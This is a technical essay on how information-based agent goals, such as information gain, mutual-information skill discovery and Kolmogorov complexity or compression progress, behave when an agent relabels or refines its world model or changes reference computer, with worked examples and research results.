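To measure the entropy of a continuous quantity, an agent needs a reference measure, which it has to take from its world model. Information gain seems not to need one, because it is the KL divergence from the agent's earlier beliefs to its later ones, and the earlier beliefs serve as the baseline. An agent that chooses experiments by expected information gain therefore ranks them the same way whether it records the side lengths of squares or their areas. The ranking can still change when the agent draws finer distinctions among its hypotheses.

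### Why relabelling leaves it unchanged

Suppose an agent's beliefs about a quantity $x$ have the density $q(x)$ before an observation and $p(x)$ after it. The agent then switches to the label $y = f(x)$, where $f$ is smooth and one-to-one. As with Jaynes's measure, the stretching factor $|f'(x)|$ divides both densities, so the information gain in the new description is

$$\int \frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}\,\log_2\frac{p(x)/|f'(x)|}{q(x)/|f'(x)|}\;|f'(x)|\,dx = \int p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

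The stretching factors cancel both inside and outside the logarithm. With several variables, the stretching factor is the absolute value of the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$), and it cancels in the same way. If the agent can list the possibilities, relabelling only changes the order of the terms in the sum.

The same is true of the expected gain. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown thing and $O$ the reading. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, prove that the average gain, over the readings the agent predicts, is the mutual information:

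$$\sum_o p(o)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid o)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta,o)\,\|\,p(\theta)\,p(o)\big) = I(\Theta;O).$$

The middle expression compares the joint density of the unknown and the reading with the density they would have if they were independent. Relabelling $\theta$ by $f$ and $o$ by $g$ divides both densities by $|f'(\theta)|\,|g'(o)|$, so these factors cancel too. Every experiment keeps its value, so the agent ranks the experiments as before.

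### Merging and splitting hypotheses

Someone rolls a fair die out of an agent's sight and tells the agent that the number is above three. If the agent tracks all six faces, this rules out half of them, so it gains 1 bit. If it tracks only whether the number is odd or even, it gains 0.08 bits, because two of the numbers 4, 5 and 6 are even and its probabilities move from 1/2 each to 1/3 for odd and 2/3 for even.

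The *chain rule* accounts for the difference. If an agent describes each outcome by a coarse part $x$ (odd or even) and a fine part $z$ (which of the three faces), then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x,z)\,\|\,Q(x,z)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big) + \sum_x P(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z\mid x)\,\|\,Q(z\mid x)\big).$$

For the die, the terms on the right are 0.08 and 0.92 bits. The second term cannot be negative, so an agent can never raise the divergence between two distributions by merging outcomes. This is the *data-processing inequality*. It also means that no calculation on a reading can yield more information about the unknown than the reading contains.

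The chain rule has a version for mutual information. If the agent splits each hypothesis $\theta$ into finer ones by adding a parameter $z$, and keeps its old probabilities for $\theta$ and for the readings under each $\theta$, then

$$I(\Theta,Z;O) = I(\Theta;O) + I(Z;O\mid\Theta).$$

The last term is the average information the reading gives about $z$ to an agent that already knows $\theta$. It is zero if no available reading depends on $z$, which gives information gain an advantage over entropy. When the agent with the coin began to count the ship's direction, the entropy of the toss rose by 1 bit immediately, but information gain rises only if the agent can also find out which way the ship points.

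A refinement never lowers an experiment's value, but it can raise some values more than others because the extra term can differ between experiments.

### Two experiments that change places

Suppose a robot thinks a rock is equally likely to be either of two minerals. Experiment A is a scratch test that identifies either mineral correctly 90% of the time. Whatever the result, the robot ends up 90% sure of one mineral. The entropy of its beliefs falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. Experiment B heats the rock until it glows in one of four colours. In the robot's model, all four colours are equally likely for both minerals, so seeing the colour gives 2 bits of surprise but no information about the mineral.

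The robot then refines its model so that each mineral comes in four equally common varieties, and the variety determines the colour. The two hypotheses become eight, each of which falls under exactly one of the old ones.

| Model | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Two minerals, random colours | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Two minerals with four varieties each | 0.53 bits | 2 bits |

The result of the scratch test doesn't depend on the variety, so the extra term in the chain rule is 0 for A, while for B it is 2 bits. The formula still applies, and A's information gain is unchanged. But a robot that can run only one experiment now heats the rock instead of scratching it.

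The refined model can make the same predictions as the old one. If heating destroys the rock, the robot can heat it only once, and both models give each colour a probability of 1/4, whatever the scratch test showed. Two robots, one with each model, would accept the same bets on every reading but choose different experiments, because one treats the colour as noise and the other as evidence of something it wants to know. If the rock survives, the old model gives each colour a probability of 1/4 on a second heating, while the refined model gives the first colour a probability of 1. Repeated heating could therefore give the robot a good reason to adopt the refined model.

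Learning the value of any hidden parameter with four equally likely values yields 2 bits, whatever the parameter describes. An agent gains almost 20 bits by reading an unknown six-digit serial number, but at most 1 bit by finding out which of two minerals it is holding. The robot's change of preference could be defended, since it has discovered that the minerals have varieties and a curious agent should want to know which variety it has. But if somebody built the robot to sort minerals, it now prefers an experiment that cannot help it do so.

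The robot could keep its old ranking by counting only information about the mineral, which is still 0.53 bits for A and 0 for B. Its goal would then refer to minerals, which are part of its world model. The robot can carry that goal into the refined model because every new hypothesis belongs to one old hypothesis. If a replacement model had nothing corresponding to the two minerals, the robot would have the same problem as the agent whose goal was to keep a region at a set temperature.

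### Gaining information while becoming less certain

Many people think of information gain as a fall in uncertainty, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that the robot, still using its original model, has scratched the rock once and is 90% sure of the first mineral. It scratches again and gets the opposite result. The two results cancel, so its beliefs return to 50% for each mineral. Its information gain is

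$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.74 \text{ bits},$$

and the entropy of its beliefs has risen by 0.53 bits. Before the second scratch, the robot would have calculated the following possibilities:

| Second result | Probability | Information gain | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 0.82 | 0.10 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Contradicts the first | 0.18 | 0.74 bits | −0.53 bits |
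| Average | | 0.21 bits | 0.21 bits |

Information gain and the fall in entropy have the same expected value for any experiment. Write $b$ for the agent's beliefs before the experiment and $a$ for its beliefs after. The information gain is $-H(a) - \sum a\log_2 b$. A Bayesian agent's beliefs after an experiment, averaged over the results it predicts, equal its beliefs before. Averaging therefore turns the second term into $-\sum b\log_2 b = H(b)$, and the whole expression becomes the expected fall in entropy. An agent that judges experiments by expected value will thus make the same choice whichever quantity it maximises.

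This equality depends on averaging over the agent's own predictions. If the rock really is the first mineral, the second scratch agrees with the first 90% of the time, not 82%. The average gain is then 0.16 bits, and the average fall in entropy is 0.28 bits.

For continuous quantities, the information gain from a single observation doesn't depend on how the agent describes the quantity, but the fall in differential entropy can. Suppose the agent learns that one of machine A's squares, whose sides range from 1 to 2, has a side above 1.5. It gains 1 bit of information whether it records sides or areas. Its differential entropy falls by 1 bit if it records sides, but by 0.75 bits if it records areas. If the side had been below 1.5, the entropy of the area would have fallen by 1.25 bits, so the average fall is 1 bit in both descriptions.

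Realised gains also don't add up, as the robot's two scratches show. The robot gained 0.53 bits from the first and 0.74 from the second, but its beliefs are back where they began, so its gain relative to its starting point is zero. Sun and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,000 random draws from a distribution over three outcomes. The sum of the one-step gains rises steadily, while the gain measured from the prior fluctuates, and the two can differ greatly. Sun and colleagues conclude that gains add up like ordinary rewards only when an agent is planning ahead. Averaged over the agent's own predictions, the gains from a series of experiments add up to the information it expects from the whole series, so it cannot expect to gain extra information by changing its mind back and forth.

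Information gain is also positive when beliefs move away from the truth. *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (Enßlin, 2025) describes Alice, who knows a coin shows heads but convinces Bob that it shows tails. Bob gains 1 bit because he goes from complete ignorance to certainty, but he knows less than before. Enßlin calls this the *apparent* information gain. He proposes measuring the *achieved* gain, which is the initial divergence between Bob's beliefs and the best-informed state minus the divergence that remains. The achieved gain is negative when someone is misled.

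For the robot's second scratch, the achieved gain is −0.85 bits if the rock is the first mineral and +2.32 bits if it is the second. The robot cannot tell which is true, so it can only weight these two numbers by its new beliefs, 50% each, which again gives the apparent gain of 0.74 bits. Achieved gain may be a better measure of learning, but an agent can't compute it from its own beliefs, so it is not an information goal as defined here.

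### What information gain depends on

The value of an experiment depends on the prior. The same scratch test is worth 0.53 bits to a robot that is evenly divided between the minerals and 0.21 bits to one that is 90% sure. The prior also determines whether the refinement reverses the ranking. If the robot believes that 97% of rocks of each mineral belong to one variety and 1% to each of the others, heating is worth 0.24 bits and the scratch test still ranks higher. The old model contains no varieties, so the robot can't use it to choose between these priors.

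The *hypothesis class* limits what the agent can learn. Sun and colleagues give the example of an agent whose predictions depend on an unknown number only through its sign, so it can never learn anything else about the number. They also consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The expected information from tossing it grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tosses. An agent that considers only a fair coin and a two-headed one can gain at most 1 bit in total. Broadening the class therefore gives the agent a reason to keep tossing the coin when it would otherwise have stopped.

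*Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (Little and Sommer, 2011) illustrates how the prior and the hypothesis class together affect how much an agent learns from one observation. Its simulated agents learn how each action moves them between states, and each agent's prior is the distribution that generated its world. In a *Dense World* with ten states, where every transition is possible, seeing a transition once raises the probability the agent assigns to it from 0.10 to 0.18. In a maze with four rooms within reach, that probability rises from 0.25 to 0.63. In a *1-2-3 World*, the first action always leads to a single state, so one observation makes the agent certain where it leads.

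An agent also has to decide which variable it wants information about, such as a fixed parameter of the world, a hidden state that changes over time or a future reading. Little and Sommer tabulate six measures for assessing or guiding exploration, and papers differ in which measure they call "information gain". *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) fits several information-based motivations, including empowerment, knowledge seeking and predictive information, into one formal framework. Predictive information concerns how much past readings reveal about future ones. An agent can pursue any of these motivations using the same method to update its beliefs and select actions.

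These choices give different numbers even for the robot's scratch test. One scratch gives 0.53 bits about the mineral but only 0.32 bits about the result of the next scratch, because the next result depends on the mineral but is also subject to error. Information about future readings has the advantage of depending only on the probabilities of the readings, so a refinement that changes no predictions cannot change its value. An agent that seeks this information doesn't have to choose hypotheses, but its goal is tied to its sensors. If heating destroys the rock, the colour has no bearing on any later reading, and the heating is worth 0 bits in both models.

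KL divergence also compares two distributions over the same set of possibilities, so an agent that replaces a model of atoms with one of quantum states cannot use it to calculate how much information the change gave it. Even adding one possibility can make the gain infinite. If we treat snow as having had probability 0 in the weather diary before the diarist thought of it, giving it probability 0.1 produces an infinite gain. No Bayesian update could make this change because, as Enßlin points out, an update multiplies prior probabilities by finite numbers, which leaves a zero at zero. The agent can apply the formula again once it has the new model and a new prior.

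### Chentsov's theorem

For small changes, a theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov rules out most other measures that share the invariance of KL divergence but avoid its other features. One might want such a measure because information gain depends so much on the hypotheses.

The coins an agent considers possible can be placed on a line by their probability of heads, from 0 to 1. The distance between a coin with probability 0.50 and one with 0.51 could be defined as 0.01, but subtracting their odds instead would give a different distance. Chentsov's theorem concerns measures of distance that depend on neither the labels of the hypotheses nor irrelevant details in the data. The second requirement uses the idea of a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about the unknown quantity. For a hundred tosses of a coin, the number of heads is a sufficient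 statistic, because the order of the heads and tails adds nothing about the coin's bias. Distances must stay the same when the agent replaces the data with such a summary.

Up to an overall scale, exactly one smooth measure of distance between neighbouring distributions meets these requirements. Statisticians call it the *Fisher information metric*. For the coin, the squared distance between $\theta$ and $\theta + d\theta$ is

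$$\frac{d\theta^2}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

For small steps, KL divergence agrees with this metric up to a constant factor. The divergence per toss is about 0.0003 bits between 0.51 and 0.50, and about 0.0045 bits between 0.99 and 0.98, roughly sixteen times as much. It takes far fewer tosses to tell the second pair of coins apart because one lands tails twice as often as the other.

Other measures, such as the squared Hellinger distance, have the same invariance when the steps are large. The squared Hellinger distance matches KL divergence, up to scale, only when the two distributions are close together. More importantly for an agent, the theorem determines how to measure distances within a hypothesis class that somebody has already chosen, but not which class to use. The distance it singles out reflects how easily two hypotheses can be distinguished using data, which may have little to do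 with how much the worlds they describe differ.

### The price of invariance

Suppose a robot has two behaviours, one that leaves it some distance to the left of its starting point and one that leaves it the same distance to the right. Its final position shows which behaviour it used, so the position gives 1 bit of information about the behaviour. This is true whether the distance is ten metres or one millimetre, as long as the sensors can tell left from right. Shrinking every distance by a factor of ten thousand is a relabelling, which doesn't change mutual information. A reward based on mutual information therefore doesn't increase when the robot goes further.

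This became a practical problem in *skill discovery*, a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises without a task. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random label $z$, which the agent acts on until the episode ends. The usual goal is to maximise the mutual information $I(S;Z)$ between the label and the states the agent visits. In methods such as DIAYN, by Eysenbach and colleagues, a neural network (the discriminator) predicts the label from the states, and the agent scores well when the predictions are accurate. This information is about the agent's own behaviour instead of a hypothesis about the world, but the same formula applies. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that $I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z)$ for any invertible $f$, so the goal gives no incentive to explore further.

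In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences on simulated robots. With DIAYN, the four-legged Ant learned to strike various poses on the spot instead of walking. Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah also ended closer to their initial states after training with DIAYN or DADS, another mutual-information method, than when they acted at random. The researchers explain that the label is easier to recover from predictable, static behaviour. In a task where HalfCheetah had to jump over hurdles, agents trained for longer with these two methods performed worse.

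Researchers could already get Ant to walk by showing the discriminator only the robot's position on the ground, so the agent had to make its labels recognisable from that position. This changed the variable that the information was about, and the researchers chose position because they knew they wanted the robot to move around.

### Rewards that measure distance

Park's group took a different approach and replaced mutual information with a goal that includes a distance. The agent learns a map $\phi$ from states to the space of labels, and it maximises

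$$E\big[(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))\cdot z\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le d(x,y) \text{ for all states } x, y.$$

Here, $s_0$ and $s_T$ are the first and last states of an episode, and $d$ is a measure of distance between states. The agent scores well if it moves far in the direction given by $z$. The constraint prevents $\phi$ from exaggerating small movements. For the robot with two behaviours, where $z$ is −1 or +1, the best possible score is the distance it travels, so moving ten metres scores ten thousand times as much as moving one millimetre.

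*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) derives this goal from the *Wasserstein dependency measure*, which replaces the KL divergence in mutual information with the least effort needed to turn the joint distribution of states and labels into the product of their marginals. Effort is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

The 2022 experiments used a method called LSD, in which $d$ was the Euclidean distance between states. Ant learned to travel far from its starting point in almost every direction. With 16 separate labels, it learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips. LSD also covered more ground than all the rival methods on Ant and Humanoid, including some that used hand-picked position features.

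A test with a simple moving point gives the clearest numbers. The agent first practised without any task, then had 100 steps to reach a random goal inside a square, without further training. Each score is an average over eight runs, and a score of 1 means the agent always reached the goal.

| Method | Goals up to 10 units away on each axis | Goals up to 80 units away on each axis |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 1.00 | 0.92 |
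| DIAYN | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| DIAYN, fixed starting point | 1.00 | 0.15 |

This gap doesn't come entirely from the distance term. LSD chooses a label by the goal's direction, so it can keep going that way. DIAYN has to choose a label associated with the goal's absolute position, and Park and colleagues suspect that for distant goals it chooses labels unlike any it trained with. The Ant and HalfCheetah results are more direct evidence about the effect of invariance.

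Euclidean distance also has drawbacks. It depends on the units, which the researchers set from 10,000 episodes of random behaviour, much as Burda and colleagues had done for curiosity rewards. When a robot arm is next to an object, moving the arm is the easiest way to cover a large distance, so the agent leaves the object alone. The 2023 work on controllability therefore defined $d$ by how unlikely a transition is under the agent's current skills, which rewards pushing an object more than waving an arm. Park and colleagues report that theirs was the first method to learn diverse object manipulation in the Fetch robot-arm environments without supervision or hand-picked features.

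*METRA* uses a third distance, the smallest number of time steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This number is the same however the agent represents the states, whereas Euclidean distance between camera images means little because a small movement can change many pixels. Park and colleagues tested the method in five environments and report that it was the first of its kind to discover diverse ways of moving for the Quadruped and Humanoid bodies from pixels alone.

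| Distance between states | What the agent gets credit for | What happens under relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Large changes in the recorded numbers | Changes with units and coordinates |
| Unlikelihood of the transition | Changes that are hard to make with current skills | Unaffected by the scale of each dimension |
| Number of time steps | States that take long to reach | Unaffected |

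The last row qualifies the claim that a goal unchanged by relabelling can't reflect size. Mutual information doesn't reflect size because it depends only on the probabilities of states and labels. The number of steps also depends on which states lead to which in the model, and this provides a measure of size that relabelling doesn't change.

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue that METRA's success largely fits within the older mutual information framework. As implemented, METRA enforces its constraint only on average, not on every step, and they prove that the goal for learning $\phi$ is then approximately a lower bound on mutual information. The goal for choosing actions is a similar lower bound plus an extra exploration term. Their simpler method based on this analysis, Contrastive Successor Features, performed comparably to METRA on six control tasks. If they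 are right, agents can learn far-reaching behaviour without an explicit Wasserstein distance. But their account still needs a particular form for the learned representation and the extra term, which they found important for exploration in their experiments. It therefore doesn't overturn the finding that maximising the mutual information between states and labels does not by itself make an agent travel.

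Later papers mostly accept that finding. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) attributes the problem to neural networks easily detecting tiny numerical differences, and *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) makes the same criticism. *SCALAR* (2026) notes that the reward can stop growing once the discriminator separates the skills perfectly. As of June 2026, *COLLIE* (2026) still described static behaviour as a risk of the mutual-information approach, and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) builds on the Wasserstein goal. These papers summarise earlier experiments, many of them by Park and co-workers, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Mutual information is still used where distance has no obvious meaning. *UpSkill* (2026), for example, uses it to make a language model's answers more varied, and the difference between two answers can't be measured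 in metres or time steps.

A designer who uses a distance $d$ has to choose which one, and *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) observes that each choice results in a different method. The choice brings back the dependence on the world model that information goals seemed to avoid. Euclidean distance is defined on the states of one particular model. Step counts are easier to carry over, because an agent can compute them in any model that has states and actions, but refining the model can still change what they reward. Suppose a robot stands next to a dial with a thousand notches and can turn it one notch per step. If the robot's model leaves out the dial, it can get far from the starting state only by walking. If the model includes the dial, turning it two hundred notches takes the robot as far, in steps, as walking for two hundred steps.

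## Compression: description length up to a constant

An agent needs a probability distribution to compute entropy or information gain. *Kolmogorov complexity* instead measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the tosses written out. An agent that wants its percepts to be as compressible as possible can use this measure without naming any states or hypotheses, but the length depends on which computer runs the programs.

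### The invariance theorem

Write $|p|$ for the length of a program $p$ in bits. The complexity of a string $x$ on a computer $U$ is

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

A computer is *universal* if it can imitate every other computer once it has a fixed string that describes the other one. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) compares this string to a compiler, which lets programs written in one language run on a machine built for another. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal computers $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

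$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Because $U$ is universal, there is a translator $t$ such that $U$, given $t$ followed by any program $p$, prints what $V$ prints when given $p$. Let $p$ be the shortest program for $x$ on $V$. Then $t$ followed by $p$ prints $x$ on $U$, so

$$K_U(x) \le |t| + K_V(x).$$

The same argument with a translator $t'$ in the other direction gives $K_V(x) \le |t'| + K_U(x)$. Neither translator depends on $x$, so $c$ can be the length of the longer one.

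For long records the constant hardly matters. If $c$ is 500 bits and an agent has recorded a million percepts, the two computers' description lengths differ by at most 0.0005 bits per percept. An agent that ranks activities by how compressible they are in the long run will therefore get the same ranking from either computer, unless two activities tie. But an agent usually has to choose between particular, finite records, and there the constant can change the ranking.

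### Two strings and two computers

Suppose that $c$ is 500 bits and that one action would produce the record $x$ and another the record $y$.

| | Shortest program for $x$ | Shortest program for $y$ | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $U$ | 1,000 bits | 1,300 bits | $x$, by 300 |
| On $V$ | 1,400 bits | 900 bits | $y$, by 500 |

Each length has changed by 400 bits, which the theorem allows, and the order has reversed. If the gap on $U$ is $d = K_U(y) - K_U(x)$, then $y$ can become up to $c$ bits shorter on $V$ while $x$ becomes up to $c$ bits longer, so

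$$K_V(y) - K_V(x) \ge d - 2c.$$

When the reference computer changes, the goal stays defined and its value changes by at most $c$. The theorem guarantees the same ranking of two records only if the gap $d$ between them exceeds $2c$, here 1,000 bits.

For example, suppose the shortest program for $y$ on $U$ begins with a 400-bit routine that $V$ has built in. On $V$, $y$ then needs only the other 900 bits. But $V$ requires a 400-bit preamble before any program that does not use the routine, so $x$ needs 1,400 bits. $U$ can imitate $V$ with a translator that contains the routine and perhaps 100 bits of instructions.

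*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives a more extreme case. Let $s$ be the result of a million coin tosses. On a natural computer $U_{\text{nice}}$, the shortest program for $s$ is almost certainly about a million bits long. Define a second computer, $U_{\text{bad}}$, that prints $s$ if its input is 0 and otherwise expects a 1 followed by a program for $U_{\text{nice}}$. $U_{\text{bad}}$ is still universal, since it can run any program for $U_{\text{nice}}$ with one extra bit, but on $U_{\text{bad}}$ the complexity of $s$ is 1 bit. The same construction works for any string, so although each pair of computers has its own $c$, no single $c$ works for all pairs.

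An actual agent has a further difficulty, because no general method finds the shortest program for a given string. As *The World Is Bigger!* describes, the agent can run all possible programs in parallel and remember the shortest one so far that printed the string. The length of that program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, and it never rises. Two records can therefore change places in the agent's ranking as it keeps computing, even with no new observations and no change of computer.

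### Relabelling or refining the record

A light sensor reports brightness as a number from 0 to 255. Lamp A brightens steadily through all the levels, and lamp B passes through the same levels in a randomly chosen order. A short program can print lamp A's record, because it only has to count. A program for lamp B's record has to contain the order, which takes about 1,684 bits ($\log_2(256!)$). An agent that wants a short record therefore watches lamp A.

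Now the manufacturer replaces the sensor with one that numbers the same levels in lamp B's order. Lamp B's record now counts from 0 to 255, while lamp A's looks shuffled and takes about 1,684 bits to describe, so the agent watches lamp B. A rule that converts the old numbers to the new ones also takes about 1,684 bits. Each record's description length has changed by about that amount, and the difference between the two lengths has changed by about twice as much, which is close to the largest change the theorem permits.

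Renaming outcomes can change their Kolmogorov complexity by up to the length of a program that does the renaming, but it doesn't change the entropy of outcomes that the agent can list. For a simple rule such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, this length is small, and the agent can usually ignore it.

The invariance theorem doesn't cover refinement, because a refined record contains facts that the old one lacked. Suppose a weather diarist wants a compressible diary and can move either to a town where it rains every day or to one where it rains at random on one day in ten. A year's diary takes almost no bits in the first town and about 171 in the second, so the diarist prefers the first. The diarist then starts to distinguish drizzle from downpour, and in both towns each rainy day is independently and equally likely to be either. A year now takes about 365 bits in the first town and about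 208 in the second, so the preference reverses. The added length grows with the length of the diary, so no constant can bound it.

Replacing the world model, however, does not change a record of raw percepts. The model is only one of the programs that could print the record, and a better model is a shorter program. A goal defined by description length therefore survives a change of model better than one defined by entropy over the model's states. As with information about future readings, though, this is because the goal refers to the agent's sensors.

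### Compression progress

An agent whose only goal is a short record can stay in the dark. Schmidhuber (2008) uses this case in *Driven by Compression Progress* to argue for a different reward. He points out that an agent in a dark room soon has a completely predictable history, and an agent in front of a screen of white noise has an incompressible one. Both are boring because neither agent can learn to compress its data any further. He therefore rewards *compression progress*, the number of bits the agent saves when its compressor improves.

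The agent stores its whole history of actions and percepts. While it acts, a separate process tries to improve the compressor. Let $h$ be the history so far, and let $C(p,h)$ be the length of the compressed history under compressor $p$. When the agent replaces $p_{\text{old}}$ with $p_{\text{new}}$, its reward in the simplest version is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h).$$

Schmidhuber insists on testing both compressors on the same data. Otherwise the agent's score would fall whenever it saw something new, since a longer history usually takes more bits.

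For example, an agent might have recorded 1,000 falling apples at 50 bits each. It then discovers the law of gravity, which takes 500 bits to write down and reduces each record to 10 bits for measurement error. The history shrinks from 50,000 bits to 10,500, and the agent receives a reward of 39,500 bits. Schmidhuber describes general relativity as further progress of the same kind, because it explains deviations from Newton's predictions. He calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode them in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling.

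An agent that reads an unknown serial number gains information but makes no compression progress, because it cannot store random digits in fewer bits than before. For a fixed history, compression rewards cancel when the agent changes its mind and then changes it back, whereas realised information gains can accumulate. Shortening the description from 1,300 bits to 1,000 gives a reward of 300, and returning to 1,300 gives a reward of −300.

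Schmidhuber accepts that his measure depends on the observer. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), an earlier paper on the same principle, he concludes that any objective theory of good art "must take the subjective observer as a parameter". In the 2008 paper he adds that observers with different senses and different methods of improving their compressors will prefer different data. He suggests, for instance, that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than some pop music because most listeners find its structure harder to detect, and that people with some training in it tend to like it more. He measures the ultimate limit of compression by the shortest program "for the given hardware". This dependence helps him explain why tastes differ, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a goal that stays the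 same when the agent changes.

### When the compressor changes

Compression progress is a difference between two lengths, so the constant $c$ cancels if the agent moves to a new computer by running all its old programs through a translator. Every program then grows by the same number of bits, and every reward stays the same. But if the agent instead looks for the shortest version of each compressor on the new computer, the lengths can change by different amounts, which can change the rewards. Suppose $x$ and $y$ in the table above are two explanations of the same history. On $U$ the agent earns 300 bits for replacing $y$ with $x$, whereas on $V$ it earns 500 bits for replacing $x$ with $y$.

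Refinement does less harm to compression progress than to description length. When the weather diarist starts to record drizzle and downpour separately, each rainy day takes an extra bit under both the old compressor and the new one, so the extra bits cancel. If the new details follow a pattern, the diarist can be rewarded for finding it, and this can change which town offers more progress.

The agent's class of compressors also matters. Schmidhuber gives the example of the decimal expansion of π. A short program can print all its digits, but a compressor that uses only statistics cannot shorten it, because the digits seem to occur as often as they would at random. An agent that upgrades from statistics to searching for programs can therefore make a great deal of progress on data it had treated as noise.

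Even with the computer and the class of compressors fixed, the reward depends on where the agent starts. Suppose two agents can each study tide records or piano recordings, and both end up with the same compressor.

| | Tide records | Piano recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Final length for both agents | 200 bits | 600 bits |
| Starting length, good compressor | 250 bits | 900 bits |
| Starting length, poor compressor | 2,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

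The agent with the good compressor can save 50 bits on tides and 300 on music, so it studies music. The agent with the poor compressor can save 1,800 on tides and 400 on music, so it studies tides. The second agent also receives much more total reward for reaching the same final state.

An agent with a poor compressor isn't necessarily ignorant of the world, so we can't always defend its choice of what to study by saying that a beginner ought to study different things from an expert. If the agent stores 8-bit sensor readings in 64-bit fields, it can gain 56 bits of reward per reading by changing the format, and the sensor that delivers the most readings becomes the most rewarding thing to study. Schmidhuber's procedure starts from an "initial data compressor" and leaves the choice of compressor to the designer.

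### The search for a natural computer

Some of this arbitrariness would disappear if one reference computer were the natural choice. Most people would say that $U_{\text{nice}}$ is more natural than $U_{\text{bad}}$, and Müller tried to formalize that judgement using the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because the translator has to contain $s$.

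Müller used this asymmetry to define a random walk over all universal computers. Feeding a computer one bit of input turns it into another computer, which handles all later input as the original would have after that bit. At least one of the two resulting computers is always universal. If both are, the walk moves to each with probability one half. The walk goes directly from $U_{\text{bad}}$ to $U_{\text{nice}}$ but has almost no chance of going directly back. If the walk settled into a stable long-run pattern, the share of time it spent at each computer could serve as that computer's weight. Averaging over all computers with these weights would give a complexity that did not depend on the choice of computer.

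The walk does not settle. Müller constructs a chain of universal computers $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads its next $i$ bits and, unless they are all zeros, becomes $M_{i+1}$. The walk continues along the chain from $M_i$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$, so the probability that it never leaves is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots \approx 0.289.$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ has at least that probability of never returning, which rules out stable weights for the set of all universal computers.

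A second proof shows that relabelling causes the failure. If a computer prints a string, another computer can do the same calculation and then rename the output by some computable one-to-one rule. The set of all universal computers contains both, and the walk treats them identically, so any stable weights would give a string the same probability as each of its renamed versions. There are infinitely many of these, and infinitely many equal probabilities can sum to at most 1 only if they are all zero. Jaynes derived a reference measure by requiring that observers with differently running clocks agree. Here the same kind of requirement covers every computable renaming, and no probability distribution satisfies it.

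The walk can settle if restricted to certain smaller sets of computers. In Müller's example, every computer in the set starts to act like one chosen universal computer whenever a chosen string turns up in its input. The resulting weights depend less on any single computer, but somebody has to choose the string and the universal computer. Renaming all the outputs gives another set that works equally well.

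Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the constant must fail too. His theorems cover only his own method, and the wider conclusion rests on an argument about encodings. To measure the complexity of a box of gas, for example, a physicist must first write its state as a string, and can list the positions before the velocities or the velocities before the positions. Any two such encodings differ by a computable renaming, and nothing in the theory of computation favours one of them. The argument is strong against attempts to derive the computer from mathematics alone. Somebody could still prefer certain encodings because of how the physical world works, but that preference would come from a world model. *Law without law* (2017), a later paper by Müller, fixes an arbitrary universal computer.

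The choice of $U$ also affects agents with other goals. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents the theory of AIXI, an agent that considers every computable world, as having no adjustable parameters. But AIXI weights each world $\nu$ by $2^{-K_U(\nu)}$, in the notation of *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), so $U$ influences what the agent believes and does.

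### Limited computing time

The proof of the invariance theorem assumes that programs can run for any length of time, since running a program through a translator slows it down. Suppose an agent counts only programs that finish within 1,000 steps. A short program that takes 900 steps on $V$ might take 9,000 on $U$ and be excluded. If no other program for the record is both short and fast enough on $U$, the agent has to write the record out in full, and the description lengths on $U$ and $V$ can differ by almost the length of the record.

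A gentler rule is to charge for time instead of imposing a limit. Schmidhuber mentions the measure

$$l(p) + \log_2 \tau,$$

where $l(p)$ is the program's length and $\tau$ its running time, so halving the time is worth one bit. If a translator makes every program ten times slower, it adds only 3.3 bits and the invariance theorem still holds. If it squares the running time, the penalty grows with $\tau$ and no constant is enough.

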